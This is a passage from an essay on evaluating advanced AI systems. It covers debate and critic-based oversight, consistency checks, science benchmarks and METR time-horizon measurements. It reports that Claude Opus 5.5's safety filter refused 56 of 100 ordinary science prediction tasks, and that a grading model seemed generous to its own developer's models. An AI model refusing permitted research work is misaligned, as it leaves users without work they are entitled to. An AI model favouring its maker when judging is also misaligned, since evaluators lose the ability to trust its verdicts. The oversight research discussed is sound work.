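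Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged debates about a text that only the debaters could read, and did better than when they heard from a single adviser. That benefit shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so part of it came from debaters quoting useful passages. Marking a proof is more like judging a debate with access to the text, since the judge has the whole answer and the difficulty is in checking it.

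Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested that case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The table shows how much better the judge did when both copies argued than when only the proposer did. The last column is in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

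| Debaters | Judge | Task | Share of tasks the judge could solve alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | None detected |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | None detected |

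The first row is encouraging because the judge made good use of the critic even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failed pairings, the critic had no such advantage and the judge did less checking of its own. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%.

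All of the measurable benefit came from the critic's first message, and none from the rebuttals that followed. Critique-resilient benchmarking might therefore work as well without its five-turn arguments, if the judges check each criticism themselves. But these results come from only five pairings, on tasks that a program could mark, so they suggest a hypothesis about research mathematics and are not evidence for it.

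Debate also helps people, to a limited extent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Participants who questioned a single AI adviser did not improve.

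Even after a debate, these judges were wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Their confidence was somewhat informative. Among people who read a debate and then rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. Results varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

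Letting judges talk to each other is risky. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with a wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in more varied panels. A tester who uses several judges should at least record their verdicts before they confer.

Most experiments also compare debate with a rather weak alternative. Carro and colleagues told the single adviser which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. In practice, a good model would usually argue for the answer it considers right, so a person who trusted it would do well. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), no known public test had shown any such method, with human judges, to beat consulting a leading model free to choose its answer.

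Cooperation between models may help the weakest judges more than debate does. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of stronger judges by about 3%.

### Looking for contradictions

A tester can sometimes find an error without a critic or a judge by asking a model related questions and comparing its answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) call this a consistency check in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester needs a rule for how the true answers must be related. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

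Chess programs are a good test because they play far better than any person. When a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win, so a program should value the position the same before and after. Rotating the board should also leave the value unchanged if the position has no pawns or castling. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on hundreds of thousands of positions, which it rates from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black, then lowered its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to zero after Black played it.

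A beginner can see that these ratings conflict. But such failures get rarer as a program gets stronger, so testers need to look for them deliberately. A search that steered towards inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

The same approach works for forecasts, which nobody can mark until the events happen. A candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%, yet *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that AI forecasting systems still commonly break rules this simple. In research mathematics, a tester could ask a system to prove a conjecture and, in a separate session, to disprove it. If the system submits a complete argument for both, at least one must be wrong, and the tester can deduct a mark without reading either.

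A more consistent system may be more likely to be right, but a tester can't assume that it is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some of the checks. But when they adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions, it passed the checks for those contradictions more often without becoming more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes a newer method that improves both consistency and accuracy.

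Consistency can be a bad sign, because a model with a firm misconception will repeat it every time. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found in a medical case study that models which applied concepts more consistently were also more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how many shared errors this kind of check misses. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error that the tester can detect without knowing any arithmetic. If both accept only the false claim, they also share an error, but the check misses it. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions in written verdicts revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

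### Can anyone measure ability far above the best people?

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that for many tasks we could not tell if an AI system became far better than the best people. In 1970 grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves. By the late 1990s that method was failing, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Chess programs could still be measured by playing them against each other, but most fields have no such alternative.

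Manheim's best example is a system that finds cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. The answer key, written by doctors, counts this as a mistake, so the system's score goes down as it gets better at finding these cancers. Someone could discover the truth by following up with the patients a year later. Treatment recommendations are harder to check, because doctors would reject one that looked wrong to them and never find out what it would have done.

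Manheim makes exceptions for competition, checkable answers and measurable outcomes. In mathematics, where people can check proofs, Manheim thinks they will probably notice when a system can rigorously prove things that humans cannot.

The best reply to Manheim is that critique-resilient benchmarking extends the first exception to fields that have no natural contest. A system can show that it is stronger by writing questions that its rivals get wrong and pointing out their errors. People only have to recognise a specific mistake when shown it, as they can with Euler's conjecture. They don't have to produce the answers or fully understand them.

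This answers a good part of Manheim's argument, but the rules of chess determine who won, however deep the strategy, whereas a judge has to decide whether a criticism is right. If a system's advantage lies in finding errors that no judge can recognise, the judges will reject valid criticisms or leave them unresolved. The method drops unresolved cases from the scores, so the cases that best show the system's ability would be missing. Testers should therefore publish the number of dropped cases, because a rising share would suggest that the judges can no longer assess the system's criticisms.

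Criticism also does not help with the cancer scan. Even if a diagnosis is correct and no rival can point to a mistake in it, the system cannot prove that it is right until the disease appears. Manheim's argument therefore still holds wherever nobody collects these later outcomes.

### What "survived criticism" means

If an answer survives criticism, a tester can claim that the named critics, with a stated amount of time and computing, raised no objection that the named judges upheld. This claim does not give the probability that the answer is correct.

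To estimate that probability, the tester also needs to know how many of the answers were right to begin with and how many of the wrong ones the critics catch. The table assumes that the judges never uphold a criticism of a right answer.

| Share of answers right before criticism | Right among survivors if critics catch 90% of wrong answers | Right among survivors if critics catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
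| 70% | 96% | 82% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% |

On fairly easy questions, surviving the critics' review is good evidence that an answer is correct. On very hard ones, most answers are wrong to begin with and the critics probably catch a smaller share of the wrong ones, so an answer that survives may well be wrong. UQ's screening models had the same problem with unsolved questions.

A tester can estimate the share of errors that critics catch by planting errors in answers known to be right and counting how many the critics find. Some of the planted errors should be subtle, such as a missing condition in a lemma, because a changed sign is easier to spot than most real mistakes. Even then, the estimate is probably too high, because people can only plant errors they understand, and a real error may be one nobody has thought of.

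When an answer survives repeated criticism, the evidence for it is stronger if the later critics are better or use a different method. Marro and colleagues suggest keeping the questions and running them again with stronger critics, who may find errors that the first group missed. A published score should therefore include the date and the critics' names, and the tester should keep the answers so that later critics can examine them.

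## Testing scientific research where experiments decide

In biology, chemistry and much of physics, an argument with no detectable fault can still reach a false conclusion. A chemist may have good reasons to expect an additive to make a battery last longer, but the battery may fail sooner. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians have written down every axiom the proof may use, but nobody has such a list for a battery or a liver cell. Theoretical physics is closer to mathematics, which is why OpenProblemBench could include it.

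In these fields, experiments verify results as a proof checker would, but they are slow and noisy, and their outcomes depend on the conditions. A few experiments give quick, clear answers. Scientific American describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The team worked with a protein that glows green because designing the best experiment is otherwise a "hard-hard problem", where both finding a solution and verifying it are hard.

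Most research questions can't be settled by a signal as easy to see as a green glow, so testers usually use methods that are cheaper than a new experiment. They compare the system's answer with an expert's list of points, ask the system to predict a result that somebody has already measured, or have it redo a published study.

### Marking by expert rubric

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which has two sets of questions. The olympiad set has 100 public short-answer questions written by former medallists and coaches. The research set has 60, written by doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors. Each research question is a piece of a larger research problem and should take a specialist at least three to five hours. Markers score the open-ended answers to these questions with a rubric, a list of points to look for, each with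 its share of the score.

One research question concerns phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped molecules. It asks how changing the nitrogen atoms that link the parts of the ring affects the molecule, and how chemists make the altered rings. The rubric treats the drawbacks of the traditional method as one item:

| Points | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explains that the traditional method forms all the linking nitrogens in one step, which gives little control over them |
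| 0.5 | Mentions limits of the traditional method, but not this one |
| 0 | Misses the key limits or gets them wrong |

GPT-5 grades each answer against a 10-point rubric, and a score of at least seven counts as a success. For example, if a rubric has ten one-point items, an answer that gets full marks on five and half marks on four scores 7 and passes, but would score 6.5 and fail if it missed one of the half marks.

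GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set, the best overall result when the benchmark came out. Those scores are now old, and newer systems may well have done better. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists only Meta's Muse Spark, at 38.3%. No human specialists have taken the test, so nobody knows how 25% or 38% compares with what a scientist would score. The selection effect seen in Leipzig also applies here, because OpenAI discarded or rewrote questions on which its internal models did well.

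The main weakness of a rubric is that it rewards the route its author expected. Another item in the phthalocyanine rubric gives a point for describing a particular process that uses sulfur compounds called thiolates. A chemist who proposed a different and better way to make the rings would miss that point. A human expert might notice that the proposal was better and award the point anyway, but a model that follows the rubric probably wouldn't.

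An answer can also earn seven points for sound intermediate steps and still reach the wrong conclusion. Two newer benchmarks address this differently. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) marks physics research on twenty half-point items and separately judges whether the work resolved the question. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated laboratories, gives a run zero if it misses full credit on any core item. It also checks that the agent based its answer on evidence it gathered in that run, so a lucky guess does not earn full marks.

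Rubrics at least give a model criteria to apply. Without them, models judge scientific ideas leniently, as the title of *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) suggests.

### Predicting results that are not yet public

If a laboratory has run an experiment but not published it, a tester can describe the set-up to an AI and ask what happened. The tester grades the prediction against the experiment's actual result, so a correct prediction gets full credit even if the AI's reasoning was unexpected.

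*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks built from recent papers in Nature journals and 16 from unpublished laboratory work. In each task, an AI agent reads descriptions of a set of experiments and ranks them by a measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction. The agent has up to eight hours, a computer with scientific software and web access, but the rules forbid looking up the results.

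The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and the true order. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of experiments and *d* is how many places each one is from its true position. A perfect order scores 1, a random one averages 0 and a reversed one scores −1. If an agent ranks four reactions and swaps the middle two, two of them are one place off, and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

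In one task, GPT-6 Astra ranked 13 versions of a copper-catalysed reaction that differed only in one ingredient, the base. It worked for 6.6 hours and scored 0.75. Random rankings of those 13 reactions exceed 0.47 only 5% of the time, so the score is unlikely to be luck. Most tasks went less well. The table gives average scores for five of the thirteen set-ups the researchers tested.

| System | Published experiments | Tasks scored, of 100 | Unpublished experiments | Tasks scored, of 16 |
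|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.478 | 44 | 0.420 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 0.431 | 100 | 0.297 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.424 | 99 | 0.405 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 0.409 | 100 | 0.322 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.227 | 98 | 0.392 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads partly because the table leaves out tasks the model refused. Its safety filter stopped it on 56 of the 100 published tasks, mostly in biology, chemistry and medicine. If each refusal counts as −1, the grading program's default, the model's average falls to −0.329. Counting refusals would make sense for a laboratory that needs a prediction about an antibody, but not for someone studying scientific judgement.

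Qwen3.8-Max came last on the published experiments but did well on the unpublished ones. The other models may have remembered more of the published papers, but the result could also be due to chance, since no two systems differed detectably on the 16 unpublished tasks.

The main threat to tests based on published work is that a model may remember the results. Even a paper published after the model's training cutoff may have been online as a preprint for months beforehand. In 42% of the scored runs on published experiments, the agent disclosed in its report, as the rules required, that it remembered some results. In 110 of the 1,300 runs, searches or downloads turned up identifiers of the source study. Those runs scored only about 0.05 higher than comparable ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The unpublished experiments are a better safeguard, and twelve of the thirteen set-ups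 beat random guessing on them.

An average also hides how much performance depends on what the agent has to predict. Two of the unpublished tasks involved ranking the same family of battery electrolytes. All thirteen set-ups scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking them by how well they conduct ions, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages they withstand.

Like AI judges, the agents tended to make the same mistakes. Their rankings correlated more closely with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). One reason is that they tend to assume an outcome rises or falls steadily with a condition such as temperature or concentration. Where experiments differed in such a condition, a quarter of the submitted rankings matched the order of that condition almost perfectly, compared with 11% of the true rankings.

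Tu and colleagues did not test human scientists on their tasks. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts on 405 questions from papers published after March 2025. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how confident they were. The experts' predictions would therefore be far more useful to a laboratory deciding which experiments it can skip, even though overall accuracy is similar.

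These tests are expensive to build. SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of experts' time, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. Its questions also come from public papers, a problem that companies with their own laboratories can avoid. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) test models on their company's unpublished chemistry data and find a "pronounced gap" between general competence in chemistry and the judgement that experiments require. As with IMProofBench, outsiders cannot inspect the questions.

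### Reproducing a published study

In a reproduction test, an AI receives a paper and tries to obtain the same result. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses papers from astrophysics, where researchers can often work entirely with existing data. The benchmark splits 20 papers into 111 tasks, most written by one of the paper's authors. In an easy task, the AI has to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. In a hard one, it has to rebuild a method for calculating gravitational forces, which could take a specialist weeks. The researchers first remove the answers from the paper, and a program accepts a number if it falls within a tolerance set by the author. The best model in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%.

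*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. All the experiments are computer simulations. The agent can see the published values, so matching them does not show that it ran the experiment. It must therefore submit a program that carries out the whole experiment. The testers delete its saved outputs, run the program from scratch and mark only what the new run produces.

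GPT-6 Astra did best, with 59% of the available marks on average, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on 13 of the 93 papers. For 71 of the papers, no system managed a full reproduction. Astra earned 73% of the marks for setting up the scientific model and 69% for running it, but 53% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. This last step matters because a program can run without errors and print plausible numbers while simulating the wrong thing. In a task on coupling light into a chip, Astra got full marks for running the simulation and 42% for validating the result.

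The order of the top two models is uncertain. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by less than one percentage point, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, marked the parts that needed judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed generous to OpenAI's models when it judged OpenProblemBench.

Reproduction tests measure how carefully an agent works more than its ability to make discoveries, because somebody has already chosen the question, found a method that works and reported the answer. Both benchmarks also select papers whose results the testers could reproduce, so an agent never has to decide whether the original was wrong. If a paper contained an error that the testers had missed, an agent that corrected it would lose marks. Adding a few studies with known errors would show whether an agent can tell its own failure to reproduce a true result from a false claim in the paper, which is much of the reason scientists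 repeat each other's work.

### Acceptance by peer reviewers

Peer review looks like a natural test of a complete paper, because human scientists have to pass it too. The State of AI Report notes that a paper written by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, passed review in 2025 at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

Sakana had submitted three papers, and one was accepted. The company says workshops like this usually accept 60% to 70% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% for the main conference. Even at a 60% acceptance rate, at least one of three average papers would be accepted 94% of the time. The result shows that the system could write a paper that reviewers did not find much worse than usual, which was new in 2025, but workshop acceptance is a low standard.

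Reviewers also miss errors. Sakana itself pointed out citation errors in the system's work, such as crediting a 1997 method to a 2016 publication. Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so they can miss more serious errors that don't show in the manuscript. A reviewer who read a polished account of Astra's light-coupling simulation would probably not have seen what the rerun exposed.

A tester who uses peer review should report how many papers the system submitted, the venue's acceptance rate, and how much people edited or selected the papers. Someone should also rerun the experiments in any accepted paper. Reviewers remain useful for judging whether a result is interesting, since rerunning the experiments can't show that.

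### Taking a hypothesis into the laboratory

The most direct test is to try an AI's idea in a real experiment. Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, has been tested this way several times. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. In a second round, the system had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts picked three candidates to test, and one worked.

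The table lists two other projects. Each success was in cultured cells or tissue, and many drugs that work there fail in patients.

| Source of the ideas | What the laboratory tested | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Leukaemia drugs, first round | 5 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist | Leukaemia drugs, no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Co-Scientist | Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |
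| One human scientist | Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Pairs of drugs against breast cancer cells, first round | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | Pairs of drugs against breast cancer cells, second round | 4 | 3 |

These rates are not comparable because "worked" means something different in each row. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, the three successful drug pairs from GPT-4's first round beat pairs used as positive controls. For the second round, the paper reports only that three pairs had positive synergy scores, meaning the drugs did more together than expected from their separate effects. That may be an easier standard.

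KIRA6, the leukaemia drug that succeeded in the second round, shows how much the definition of success matters. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while non-leukaemia cells needed 180, so at the right dose it might kill the cancer and spare healthy cells. But two of the other three leukaemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was more harmful to the non-leukaemia cells than to those cancers. The remaining type needed 144 nanomolar, only slightly less than the non-leukaemia cells. If success had required the drug to work better on most leukaemia types than on non-leukaemia cells, KIRA6 would have failed, because it did so for only two of the four.

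Only the liver study compared the AI's choices with a scientist's. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for drug targets among the mechanisms that switch genes on and off, and one of the researchers chose two other targets from the literature. The laboratory tested drugs against all five in miniature livers grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced fibrosis, the scarring that builds up after repeated injury, but drugs against the scientist's two did not.

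This design is better than the others, but the experiment is far too small. If two of the five targets were going to work no matter who chose them, both would be among the AI's three 30% of the time by chance. The laboratory also tried only one drug against each of the scientist's targets, so a good target could have failed because the drug was poor. One of those targets had already worked in two mouse studies, so its failure here may reflect the limits of the miniature livers as much as the scientist's judgment.

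Selection is a problem in all of these studies because laboratory work takes so much time and money that researchers test only the ideas they favour. The results for the five leukaemia candidates tested don't show whether the other 25 would work, and the oncologists deserve some of the credit for the three that worked.

Gottweis and colleagues also tested Co-Scientist without running a new experiment. Microbiologists had discovered, but not yet published, that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. Given some background and asked how the DNA spreads, Co-Scientist ranked that explanation first. This is strong evidence about one question, but measuring a success rate would require many questions, chosen before anyone had seen the system's answers.

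### Why 6 successes out of 20 say little

Suppose a laboratory tests 20 hypotheses from an AI, and 6 succeed. The observed success rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Even knowing the true rate would not be enough to judge whether the AI is good at choosing hypotheses, because that depends on how hard it is to succeed. In a field where one idea in a hundred works, 30% would be exceptional. But if the experiment counts any drug that harms cancer cells at a high dose as a success, randomly chosen drugs might do as well.

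The tester needs to know how well human hypotheses do under the same conditions. The last column of the table shows how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the AI and the scientists were equally good.

| Human successes out of 20 | What the AI's 6 successes suggest | Gap due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI may be better | 9% |
| 6 | No sign of a difference | – |
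| 12 | The AI may be worse | 11% |

So the same six successes can look impressive, ordinary or poor. Even the widest gaps in the table could be due to chance. A laboratory would have to test about 120 hypotheses from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 15%.

The scientists and the AI should get the same question, background material and number of proposals, as well as the same laboratory equipment. The people who choose which proposals to test and those who judge the results should not know where each idea came from. The tester should define success before the experiments start. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* notes that such comparisons remain limited.

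Expert ratings of research ideas are no substitute for testing them. *AI hypotheses lag human* (2025) describes a study in which reviewers who did not know the source of each idea gave AI ideas for language model research higher marks than human ones. When other specialists carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, the human ideas did better.

A laboratory can also reserve some of its experiments for proposals drawn at random from each list. If those succeed about as often as the experts' picks, the experts' selection added little and the AI deserves more of the credit. If nearly all of them fail, the tester has measured how well the AI and the experts who chose from its list perform together.

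## Measuring long research projects and research judgment

A laboratory trial of a hypothesis tests one decision, but a research project involves hundreds, and researchers may not learn for weeks which were good. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure AI at this scale by the length of the tasks it can finish, experts' opinions of its choices, and how much faster research goes with its help. Most of this work concerns software and AI research, where projects can run entirely on computers.

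### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not measure how long the AI runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another in eight, it counts as a four-hour task, because √(2 × 8) = 4. A third person who gives up after ten hours does not affect the figure.

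The AI then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from eight to sixteen.

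Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths, six times each.

| Human time | Successful runs, out of 60 | Observed success | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 57 | 95% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 46 | 77% | 79% |
| 4 hours | 31 | 52% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |

The curve crosses 50% at about four hours, which is the model's time horizon. It crosses 80% at just under one hour, so users can expect the model to succeed four times out of five only on much shorter tasks.

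A model with a four-hour horizon may always succeed on some four-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. For example, METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Factors other than length therefore account for much of what makes a task hard for an AI.

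### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements on a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours (more than three working days) for public models. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times longer in a year.

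METR needed harder tasks because few of its old ones were long enough to make models fail, and finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of failures. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set released in January as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work, even if everyone succeeded, so METR has relied increasingly on estimates. The January set, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. The November set relies even more on estimates, with tasks that METR estimates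 would take people far longer than the original ones.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that colleagues might struggle to build software tasks long enough to find the limits of AI agents. By February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, though imperfectly, and either project would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. In November the best public model's measured horizon was only just above 24 hours.

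The doubling time also depends on which tasks and models METR includes. These were its estimates in January.

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024, though it looks like a great acceleration compared with the first row. Comparing figures that use the same tasks and cover equally long periods is a better way to tell whether progress has sped up.

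Estimates of individual models' horizons vary more. When METR revised its tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to just over 12.

### Errors in the human times

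METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact, although it may be based on a couple of people or an educated guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the effect of this assumption and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

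The horizons are less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people cannot finish is probably harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

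If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, that could also distort the trend, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and the newest models would get too little credit. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for an AI

A task can take a person all afternoon just because it involves a lot of typing, and a model may do it in a minute. METR avoids the most obvious cases by requiring each task to be a connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals another fault.

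This helps, but the relation between human time and AI difficulty is still uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relation was close to METR's assumption, which is reassuring about the horizons estimated for recent models, at least up to the length of the longest tasks in the data.

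*How to game the METR plot* makes a more basic complaint, that the steady doubling comes "almost tautologically" from the way METR fits its curves. On a test with one task at each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, a new model that solved one more task than the last would have double the horizon. A company could produce that doubling with a very modest improvement by training a model on tasks resembling the next one.

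The complaint is right that small gains on the test become large gains in hours. But the curve does not determine when models solve the next task, and if they stopped improving, the trend line would go flat. METR compared several trends in its original data up to March 2025 and found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that speeds up towards infinity. Developers could still train for the test, and a fresh set of tasks partly guards against this.

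Human time is also limited as a measure of the hardest research. Nobody could have timed a person proving the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, because nobody had proved it. Guesses are a weak substitute, as the contributors to Epoch AI's open problems admitted about their own. A time horizon therefore applies to work that people know how to finish, or can at least estimate.

### Whether well-specified tasks flatter AI

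METR rejects the idea that its chart is a sign that AI may soon replace much of the human knowledge workforce, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share it that way. METR's older tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

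The people METR times also lack context, so they resemble new employees or freelancers more than people who have worked on a project for years. If a repair takes a newcomer eight hours but takes the program's regular maintainer one hour, a model with an eight-hour horizon may save the maintainer only an hour.

Ramez Naam, a critic of the extrapolations, tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) by comparing METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with a 33-hour horizon according to the trend could reliably do only about an hour of real research work. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

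This is a serious discrepancy, but Naam estimated the METR horizons in his comparison from each model's score on a general index of benchmarks; METR did not measure them. Any error in that conversion affects the ratio. The difference in context would also explain some of the gap. Still, METR and Naam agree about the gap's direction, and I would not use a horizon from well-specified tasks to predict how long an AI can work unsupervised on a real research project.

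METR has also estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. So a single horizon for "AI" would be misleading even if every task were perfectly realistic.

### Tests of research judgment

Some research decisions have no quick, clear feedback. A researcher who chooses a poor direction may not find out for a year, and may never learn whether another would have worked better. This also makes research judgment hard to train in AI models. Companies have improved models at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check, but there is no such check for choosing a research direction.

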